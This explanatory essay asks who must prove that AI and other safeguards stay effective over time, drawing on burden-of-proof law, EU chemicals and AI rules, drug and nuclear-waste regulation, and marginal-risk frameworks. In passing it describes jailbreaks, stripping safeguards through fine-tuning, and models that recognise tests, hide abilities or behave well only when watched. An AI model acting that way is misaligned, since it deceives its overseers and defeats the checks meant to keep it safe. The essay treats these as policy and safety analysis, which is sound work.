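# Who must prove that a safeguard stays effective over time before deployment is approved

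## What has to be proved, and what follows if nobody proves it

When a company wants to sell a product that could hurt people, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep the product safe, such as a limit on who may buy it, a clean-up remedy, or a filter on a chatbot's answers. The party with the burden of proof must produce evidence about the safeguards and persuade the decision-maker, and it loses if the evidence falls short. Legislators have put this burden on manufacturers for some products and on regulators for others. They have also differed on whether it covers durability, meaning whether a safeguard keeps working over a stated period under the changes and attacks expected in that time.

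Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that knows enough biology to help somebody build a weapon, and has put a filter in front of it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a classifier of this sort, which reads a conversation and returns only yes or no. It should return yes if the conversation ties biological agents to deliberate harm or gives usable guidance on making or spreading them, even behind a hypothetical or academic framing, and no if the biology is clearly medical, educational or defensive and contains no guidance for an attack. Even if the company's filter does this well on release day, somebody still has to say whether it will do so in a year.

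### The parts of the burden

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) traces the confusion and separates them. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The two can fall on different parties. A statute could require the company to hand over the results of its red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to defeat the filter), since nobody else has them, but require the government to persuade a court that the filter will fail. The company would then win if the evidence were evenly balanced.

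The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. The usual standard is "more likely than not" in civil courts and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal courts. The default determines whether the model is deployed if nobody has proved anything.

The default can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years when he claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The Department of Labor followed the "true doubt" rule, under which a claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. An administrative law judge found each side's evidence equally good, so Ondecko won, and the department's review board upheld the award. The widow of Michael Santoro, a marine terminal employee, won a separate claim under the same rule. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the rule was unlawful, because federal procedure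 law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the award. Evenly balanced evidence was therefore no longer enough for an award, although nobody had found any new evidence in either case.

The same applies to the filter. Suppose that after all the testing, a fair-minded reviewer thinks it has a 50% chance of holding for the year. The model is not deployed if the company must show that the filter will more likely than not hold, but it is deployed if an objector must show that the filter will more likely than not fail.

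A stricter standard of proof makes more decisions depend on who carries the burden. If the standard is 95% confidence, a company that carries the burden wins only if the safeguard has at least a 95% chance of staying effective, and an objector who carries it wins only if that chance is 5% or less. Anywhere in between, whoever carries the burden loses. When a technology is new and evidence is thin, many real decisions probably fall in that range.

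### Safe enough, or no worse than the alternative

All of this leaves open what the party with the burden has to prove. Under an absolute standard, the remaining risk must lie below a fixed limit, whatever anybody else is doing:

$$R(t) \le L \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T$$

Here *R(t)* is the risk from the product, safeguard included, at time *t* after release, *L* is the limit, and *T* is the period that the proof has to cover. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists limits of this kind from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly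 acceptable. Because the risk must stay within the limit for every *t*, a filter that works for eleven months and collapses in the twelfth would not meet the requirement, though its average over the year might look acceptable.

A comparative standard sets the product against a baseline, which may be no product at all, an older version, a rival's product or a human doing the same job:

$$R_{\text{product}} - R_{\text{baseline}} \le m$$

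The difference on the left is the marginal risk, and *m* is the largest excess the decision maker will accept, often zero. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already use this test. Reflection AI applies what it calls a marginal risk framework to a model whose weights anyone can download (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Under this framework, the release should add no risk beyond what already exists.

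One of its results looks harmless by one of the two standards and worth a second look by the other. Beam came eighth of 13 open models on a test of routine molecular biology, with 48.5% of answers correct. That is unremarkable among the models, but a score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert biologist. Reflection AI warns that the test measures knowledge and does not establish whether a model could give harmful help, so we can't conclude much about weapons from either comparison.

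A safeguard can be better than the alternatives and still not work. Suppose a rival's filter lets through 90 of every 100 dangerous requests and the company's lets through 80. The company's filter passes the comparison even though it fails most of the time. Passing the comparative test shows only that the product's risk is at most the baseline's plus *m*. To conclude that the product also meets the absolute standard, somebody must show, with separate evidence, that the baseline's risk plus *m* is below *L*. Meeting the absolute standard does not prove that a product passes the comparative test either, since an aircraft could meet the one-in-a-billion limit and still be more dangerous than its competitor.

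### A chemicals law with both tests

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH (Regulation 1907/2006), has an absolute test and a test of alternatives in a single article. Once the EU lists a substance of very high concern in Annex XIV, Article 56(1) forbids anyone to sell or use it without an authorisation after a set "sunset date", apart from certain exemptions and transitional cases. *Article 60 Granting of authorisations* (2016) gives applicants two routes to an authorisation.

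Under Article 60(2), the European Commission must grant the authorisation if the risk is adequately controlled, as documented in the applicant's chemical safety report. The law's preamble describes control as keeping exposure below the threshold at which harm may begin, over the whole life of the substance. That threshold corresponds to *L*. Article 60(4) covers applicants who fail this test or cannot use it. The Commission may grant them an authorisation only if somebody shows that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. This is looser than the comparative formula, because benefits count and because, under Article 60(5), an alternative must be technically and economically feasible for the applicant as well as safer.

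Article 60(3) excludes some substances from the first route, including carcinogens for which nobody can determine a safe threshold and chemicals that persist and build up in living things. Some of the worst substances are therefore subject only to the test that has no fixed limit. For a carcinogen without a safe dose, this is because there is no *L* for an applicant to meet. An absolute standard for AI faces a related difficulty, since Koessler and colleagues judged that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable.

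The applicant carries the burden of persuasion on both routes. *Commission v Sweden* (2021), a Court of Justice of the European Union case about two lead-based pigments for uses such as bridge paint and road markings, shows how heavy that burden is on the second. DCC Maastricht applied in 2013 to go on selling them. The Commission thought the risk was not adequately controlled, which ruled out the first route, and in 2016 it authorised the pigments on the second. Sweden sued. The Commission needed proof that there were no alternatives before it could authorise the pigments, but its decision obliged users to report by mid-2017 on whether alternatives were available. The judges took this as a sign that the Commission did not yet know.

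The Commission argued that the lower court had set an impossible standard, because every scientific assessment leaves some uncertainty. The Court of Justice replied that the lower court had not demanded certainty. The Commission may authorise when the remaining doubts are negligible and it has examined the matter in detail. The Commission also argued that it had accepted no loss of performance in an alternative. The Court answered that this would also be unlawful, because such a rule would tend to prevent the replacement that REACH exists to promote. In any test of alternatives, whoever defines what counts as an alternative largely decides the result.

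According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a note written after the lower court's judgment, an applicant may still obtain an authorisation when a substitute is available in general but not feasible for that applicant. The benefits must outweigh the risk, and the applicant must submit a substitution plan with a list of actions and a timetable.

In the pigment case, the default allowed sales to continue, because REACH lets a company that applied in time keep selling until the Commission decides. The lower court had annulled the authorisation with immediate effect, believing that this would take the pigments off the market. But the annulment made DCC Maastricht an applicant awaiting a decision again, so it could keep selling, without the yearly caps of 2,100 and 900 tonnes that came with the unlawful decision. The Court of Justice therefore upheld the annulment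 but, to protect health, kept the effects of the annulled decision in force until the Commission made a new one. The pigments stayed on sale even though DCC Maastricht carried the burden of proof and nobody had established that it met that burden. Putting the burden on the developer therefore does not by itself keep a product off the market during the dispute.

On either route, Article 60(8) and (9) require the authorisation to have a review period, which the Commission sets case by case, and normally conditions that include monitoring. For the pigments, the period ran to May 2019 for two of the six uses and to May 2022 for the rest. The law firm Keller and Heckman concludes from another REACH dispute, the *ClientEarth* case, that the Commission may not overlook flaws in an application and compensate by setting an earlier review. Both routes seem likely to remain. The Commission dropped its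 plans for a full revision of REACH in April 2026, and changes to the authorisation procedure no longer appear to be planned, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

### Why time needs its own argument

A safeguard can pass an honest and competent test on release day and fail later. One reason is that attackers learn. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Cases* that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's restrictions, than users collectively will after release, so the test may be weaker than the attacks that follow. Small monthly risks also add up. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody finds a lasting way around the safeguard, the chance that it survives the year is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

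The product changes too, because the company retrains the model or gives it new tools, and the old test results then describe something it no longer sells. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, describe how evidence can stop supporting a safety claim after such a change. With AI the change is often deliberate. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, such as a good grasp of its own situation. The reviewers pointed out that some of those abilities make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. They recommend that anyone reviewing such an argument find out how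 long it is supposed to stay valid, and why.

*R(t)* can also rise because the surroundings change, even if the filter's error rate stays the same. This happens if laboratory equipment gets cheaper, or if another AI tool can complete the partial answers that the filter lets through. Jaradat and Graydon count outdated assumptions about the operating environment among the things that invalidate evidence. An AI filter is exposed to opponents, updates and changes in its surroundings, whereas a pigment has no opponent and receives no updates, so a chemicals regulator mostly has to watch the surroundings.

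Engineers of autonomous systems deal with this by arguing the two points separately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has one branch to show that the system is acceptable initially and another to show that it remains acceptable as things change. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) relies mainly on data from the road in the later phase. The equivalent for an AI model is monitoring after release. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), this turns static safeguards into ongoing ones, provided the model remains under its developer's control. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor their copies or repair the filter on them.

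The usual document for this is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. It has four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The scope includes the period for which the argument holds. Clymer and colleagues tie the whole argument to a "deployment window", for which the developer might have to show that the probability of catastrophe is below, say, 0.1%. Extending the window requires a reassessment. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build software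 around it. Once progress has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The company with the biology filter would likewise have to name the period its argument covers and state what would void the argument before that period ends.

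## The position that the developer must prove lasting safety first

On this view, the company with the biology filter must keep its model off the market until it has shown that the filter works and will keep working, and objectors don't have to prove anything.

### Why the developer

The developer knows the most about the product. It trained the model, has the records of tests that went badly, and can examine versions that no outsider will see. It also collects the revenue, which can cover the cost of testing. An outside group that spends a million dollars looking for weaknesses in the safeguard earns nothing, whether or not it finds any.

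The burden of proof also affects how much a company wants to look for weaknesses in its own filter. If objectors must prove danger, any weakness the company finds helps their case. A company that must prove safety has to test the filter before it can sell the model.

Another argument is that some mistakes are permanent. Nobody can undo a pandemic or recall a model once strangers have copied it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model and experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with a few training examples, for as little as $200. The burden of proof before release matters less when a company can repair a mistake afterward.

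Much of the AI debate started with a 2023 post on an AI safety forum. Its writer complained that some auditors who test models for dangerous abilities had wrongly accepted the job of finding evidence of danger, and that if they found none, everybody would presume the model safe. The writer wanted companies to prove safety instead, and a government body or a government-approved one to review the evidence.

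Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and auditors find such a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. They stop 60 models and clear 940, of which 40 are dangerous, so a cleared model has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. That is down from 10% before the audit, but few people would accept it for a model that could help with a biological weapon. Auditors will probably miss some dangers. CFG notes that some abilities appear only after release, when users add tools or further training, and that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

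### What affirmative safety asks for

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) turned this complaint into a proposal for regulation. The regulator would list categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below every limit. The example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for serious damage to democratic institutions through misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The proposal is based on nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

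The developer could support its case with evidence about the model's behaviour, its internal workings and the way it was built. Behavioural evidence comes from running the model on many varied inputs, including hostile ones. In one test, called sandwiching, a novice trains the model on a task by giving it feedback. An expert then examines the result and should notice if the model has learned to tell the novice what they want to hear instead of giving correct answers.

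Evidence about a model's internal workings is meant for cases where its behaviour isn't enough to judge it. Suppose one model follows instructions because of its training, and another follows them only when it detects that it is being watched. In testing, both give the same answers. Wasil and colleagues would have the developer show that its tools can tell such models apart by their internal workings alone, perhaps by picking out an unknown number of deceptive models from a group of 100. They also suggest checking whether the developer can predict what its model will do in new situations. This is probably the most valuable evidence on the list for a claim about the future, because old test results reveal little about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

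Evidence about how the model was built would ideally be a mathematical proof that the model stays within certain bounds. The developer would also have to show that it can protect the model from theft and withdraw it quickly in an emergency, and that its staff take safety seriously.

In 2024 much of this evidence did not exist. Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding about a model's internals that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. They also left a gap on durability, because they propose risk limits without a time period (an *L* but no *T*, in the notation of the previous section). A limit of 1 in 100,000 is strict if it applies per year, but if it applies per day, it allows a risk of about 1 in 270 per year.

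### Drugs: proof by the maker, for no fixed period

People who want developers to carry the burden of proof often cite American drug law. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence that its drug was safe, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, nearly reached the American market under this rule. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period.

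In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which barred any new drug from sale until the FDA had approved it. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. The FDA then applied the new test to drugs it had let through since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, about three in ten, not effective. Some of these may have worked without anybody having proved it, but doctors had prescribed them for years and they had stayed on the market. This is perhaps the best historical evidence for the position, because it shows how many products lacked proof that they worked when nobody had to provide it.

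The manufacturer must supply "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. These investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the claimed effect when used as labeled. The statute does not require certainty or proof that the drug is better than existing ones. Since 1997 the FDA may accept a single good trial if other evidence confirms it.

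The statute does not say how long the effect must last either. That depends on the use stated on the label, so a painkiller only has to work for hours, while a drug for a chronic disease has to work for longer. Even so, trials are short compared with use. Companies usually test antidepressants for six to eight weeks, though many patients take them for years. On safety, an international guideline that the FDA follows generally calls for results from about 100 patients treated for a year before a drug is approved for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening.

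Antibiotics are the closest drug equivalent to an AI filter, because bacteria adapt to them as attackers adapt to filters. The manufacturer must show in trials that an antibiotic cures infections, but not that bacteria will still be susceptible in ten years, and often they are not. Drug law is therefore a good precedent for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but a weak one for requiring proof that a safeguard will last.

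### Nuclear waste: proof for a million years

No American regulator has required proof of safety over a longer period than at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy planned to bury spent reactor fuel. The Department, in the developer's position, had to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the site would meet limits set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2001 the EPA required the Department to show that for 10,000 years a person living near the site would receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the buried waste. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

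A federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 10,000-year period in 2004, in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*. Congress had ordered the EPA to set standards consistent with the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years, since the highest doses might come much later. It had advised assessing the site up to the time of greatest risk, within the roughly one million years for which the local geology should be stable. The court held that the EPA could not depart from this advice in the way it had, but did not decide how long the period should be.

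In 2008 the EPA kept its 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a 100-millirem limit from then until one million years. In the notation above, *T* became a hundred times longer, but *L* became almost seven times higher for the added period.

The EPA required the Department to show a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the limits. The rule describes this as less than absolute proof, because absolute proof of how the mountain will behave over 900,000 years is unattainable. The Department could not leave out an important factor merely because it was hard to measure, but it did not have to assume the worst value for every factor. It ran a computer model of the site many times, varying factors such as how fast the containers corrode and how much water seeps in, and compared the average dose with the limit.

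The EPA also narrowed the proof by requiring the Department to assume that society, human biology and human technology would stay as they were when it applied, except in one prescribed scenario in which somebody drills into the site. This is sensible for a repository, because the regulator can't do much with guesses about the technology of the year 500,000. The same assumption would make a proof about an AI filter useless, because it would exclude the main thing that defeats such filters, which is people finding new ways around them.

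The Commission's staff concluded in 2014 that the design met the long-term limits. By then Congress had stopped paying for the project, and the Commission never decided whether to license it. The evidence still satisfied the staff, which counts against the idea that long-term proof is impossible. A second repository, in the salt beds of New Mexico, opened in 1999 after the EPA had certified it under a 10,000-year standard. In 2014 a waste drum burst underground and released some radioactive material to the surface. The 10,000-year analysis covered the site only after closure, so the accident did not refute it. But the accident does show that a developer can satisfy a regulator about the distant future and still have a release in year 15.

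### The European Union's version for AI

Among the rules in force for frontier AI, the EU's AI Act comes closest to this position. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Providers must evaluate these models with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

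The Act contains little detail on what would count as proof. That detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance. According to Soares, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a company to proceed with a model only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification, normally by the day of release.

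The Code deals with durability more directly than drug law does. If a company can foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable, it must first take measures to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". It must leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities later improve or people get around its safeguards. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update its report if one occurs. The company with the biology filter might write that its justification lapses if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on most requests. For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

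The Code still falls well short of what Wasil and colleagues wanted. They wanted the regulator to set the limits, whereas under the Code each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The default also differs, because a company needs no permission to release a model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim one. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the Commission has to act first, and it can fine a company only after finding that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In the terms of the previous section, the developer carries the burden of production, and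 much of the burden of persuasion stays with the Commission.

The AI Office took its first formal step in late August 2026 by sending providers requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office may carry out an evaluation itself. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August had been very cooperative and that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. Soares puts the Office's AI safety team at 38 people, so it could probably examine only a few providers' justifications closely.

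### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stricter default for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market.

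According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and deceptive or agentic behaviour, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on the board. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, though start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. (Bills in Congress on blocking releases raise the question of what the government would have to prove, which a later section takes up.)

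The plan would place a real burden on the developer, since a model that fails the tests stays off the market. But passing the tests does not prove that a model is safe. The standards body decides what to look for, and a model can be sold if it finds nothing, so the developer benefits from whatever the tests miss, much as in the arrangement criticized in the 2023 forum post. Under the condition that the tests be "effective and robust", every model may be released until somebody has shown that the tests work, so the first burden of proof falls on whoever designs them.

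Hassabis would have companies work with the standards body on critical vulnerabilities discovered after release. The body would also update its tests every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had urged such testing since 2023, was delighted. A reader replied that companies which know a test in advance will train their models to recognise it and behave well, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Quarterly updates would make that harder, but they would not require a developer to show at release that its filter will stay effective through the year.

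By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards authority, modeled on FINRA, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Leading developers also signed a White House accord that month, but it is voluntary and has no penalties, as PYMNTS notes in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. None of these steps yet requires a developer to prove anything before releasing a model in the United States.

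### Is the rule a ban?

Critics of the 2023 forum post replied that nobody knows what a proof of safety for such a model would look like, so requiring one would amount to a ban on AI development. One of them added that if regulators did not enforce the rule literally, companies might comply in ways that had little to do with safety. They might submit a six-thousand-page file that only a large firm with a compliance department could produce, or prove something narrow, such as that the model never outputs a racial slur.

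The critics were right about the state of the science. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new for good quantitative analysis. A limit of 1 in 100,000 is also hard to check by experiment, because nobody can release a model 100,000 times and record how often a catastrophe follows.

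One supporter of the post suggested the term "burden of evidence" instead. A company would report, for example, that it had spent a certain amount on red-teaming and found no problems. This makes the rule easy to satisfy but gives up much of the post's aim. An auditor who finds no problems produces the same kind of evidence, which the post argued isn't enough. The rule would still make the company pay for the search and count a poor search against it.

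Limits on risk are a better answer to the objection that the rule requires certainty. Wasil and colleagues ask for a low probability of disaster, and the EPA asked for a reasonable expectation. Neither requires mathematical proof, and the Commission's staff did find that the EPA's standard was met. But the engineers at Yucca Mountain could base their models on measurements of rock, water and metal, while an AI developer has much less evidence for estimating how clever next year's attackers will be. A limit sets how much risk is acceptable but leaves open how the developer can show that the risk is that low.

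Regulators can also demand more evidence for more dangerous models. Under the Code, the depth of the assessment should be proportionate to the risk, and most AI systems are too small to count as posing systemic risk. A developer can also narrow the claim it has to prove. It may be impossible to show that a filter will hold against the whole internet for a year, but much easier to show that it will hold for three months among 200 vetted biologists whose accounts the company can close. The Code lists this sort of staged access among its examples of safeguards. I expect a strict rule would lead to many releases of this kind and few outright refusals. But if anyone can download a model's weights, the company can't choose the users or end their access, so the rule might well amount to a ban on releasing dangerous models this way.

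Some supporters accept that. The forum writer thought companies should have to develop tests that can prove safety, and that everyone should err on the side of caution until they do. Wasil and colleagues quote with approval a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that development and deployment should cease when catastrophic risks are present, until somebody can manage them. But this principle applies only after somebody has established that a system presents an unacceptable risk, so it does not cover the harder case, in which nobody knows whether it does.

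Whether a ban is right in that case depends partly on what happens while the company waits. In another reply to the 2023 post, a commenter worried that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one get ahead. If a rival already sells a model with a worse filter, keeping the company's model off the market may not make anyone safer.

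## The position that a product need only be no worse than what already exists

Supporters of a comparative standard would allow a release that adds nothing to the danger from models already on sale. Nobody would have to show that the new model or the existing ones are safe.

### The case for comparing

The public is exposed to every model on the market, so it has reason to care about the total risk. If the company's model refuses to help someone with a weapon, that person can ask the rival's model instead. Keeping the company's model off the market then prevents no attack, and it deprives doctors and biologists of a useful tool. It could even do harm if customers go to the rival and pay for its next model.

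The company also has less to prove about the future, because its filter has to hold only while it makes a difference, rather than for the whole period *T*. If somebody gives away an equally capable model with no filter in month five, the company's filter prevents much less from then on, so proof that it would have lasted until month twelve matters little.

A comparison can also be easier to measure. Suppose the expected yearly harm from a model is

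$$R = n \cdot s \cdot h$$

where *n* is the number of people who try to misuse it, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm that a success does. Nobody has good estimates of *n* or *h*. But a company can give the new model to one group of volunteers and the baseline to another, score both groups on harmless stand-in tasks, and get some idea of how *s* changes. If *n* and *h* are the same either way, then

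$$R_{\text{product}} - R_{\text{baseline}} = n \cdot h \cdot (s_{\text{product}} - s_{\text{baseline}})$$

The difference is zero or less whenever the new model helps no more than the baseline, whatever *n* and *h* are. A regulator can therefore avoid estimating *n* and *h*, but only if the accepted excess *m* is zero. If the regulator allows a small increase, somebody must estimate both to know how much harm it amounts to.

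Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) agree that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Their policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, cites a precedent in European transport regulation, a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. They object only to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They write that it's hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline has killed more people.

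### How the idea entered AI policy

The comparison became prominent in AI through an argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Critics listed harmful uses of these models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) replied that such a list proves little if people could already do the same things with a search engine or a closed model. It proposed that a risk assessment should identify the threat, describe the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and then show what risk open models add. The assessment should also consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

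They found that most existing studies of misuse had not done this, and that the research was too limited to establish the marginal risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, they thought that open models had made the problem of fake sexual images of real people considerably worse.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the idea in a July 2024 report on open models, commissioned by the White House. It advised the government not to restrict the release of model weights for now, but to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. The NTIA considered marginal risk partly to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to release another. Some later company policies are harder to reconcile with that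 caveat.

### Five baselines, two answers

A comparative standard requires someone to choose a baseline. Williams and colleagues list a human, an older version, a rival's model and the world at an earlier date, such as 2023. Companies also compare a model with having no AI at all. Amazon, for instance, asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and tools such as internet search.

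Suppose the company with the biology filter tests its new model by asking volunteers without a biology degree to plan a harmless laboratory procedure. With the model's help, they get 50% of the steps right. The company does not accept any score above the baseline.

| Baseline | Steps right with this help | Result for the new model (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 15% | Fails |
| Best model of 2023 | 25% | Fails |
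| The company's previous model | 45% | Fails |
| A rival's model now on sale | 55% | Passes |
| A human expert on call | 70% | Passes |

If the company allowed an excess of five percentage points, the model would also pass when compared with its predecessor. The model and its filter are the same in all of these results.

The right baseline depends on the question. Today's market is the natural choice for deciding whether one more release will change anything this year. Comparing with the world of 2023 shows how much danger AI has added in total. That baseline stays fixed, whereas the rival's model and the company's previous one get more capable every few months, which is why critics worry about small increases adding up. The human expert is a fair baseline only if the attacker could have hired one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses this in its definition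 of one threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do what, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Users can train the refusals out of such models, so in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss.

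The researchers took the role of an attacker, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. They then compared the fine-tuned versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

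The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both areas. Compared with the other open models, it may have raised the available level of biological ability, but only slightly. OpenAI counted these findings among its reasons for releasing the models.

The comparison with o3 shows more than the comparison with other open models, which shows only that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level of ability at which its own rules require strong safeguards, so a model weaker than o3 should be below that level too. This separate judgment brings the comparative result closer to an absolute one, but the result is only as reliable as the judgment.

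The design also avoids the hardest part of proving durability, because the researchers assumed from the start that the safeguards would fail. But they could use only the training methods and tools of 2025, and someone with better ones can still download the same weights and get more capability from them.

### The competitor clauses

OpenAI tested a new product against models that its researchers could run themselves. Several companies have gone further and reserved the right to weaken existing safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. The first versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks contained little or nothing about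 this.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. It dates from the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025 and still current when Williams and colleagues wrote. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in a tracked area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this, and may then lower its own requirements in that area only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

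Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it dropped that sentence but kept much of the reasoning, arguing that some measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. It may also adjust the level of security it recommends for a model whose abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. The passages that Williams and colleagues reproduce don't include conditions like OpenAI's duty to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

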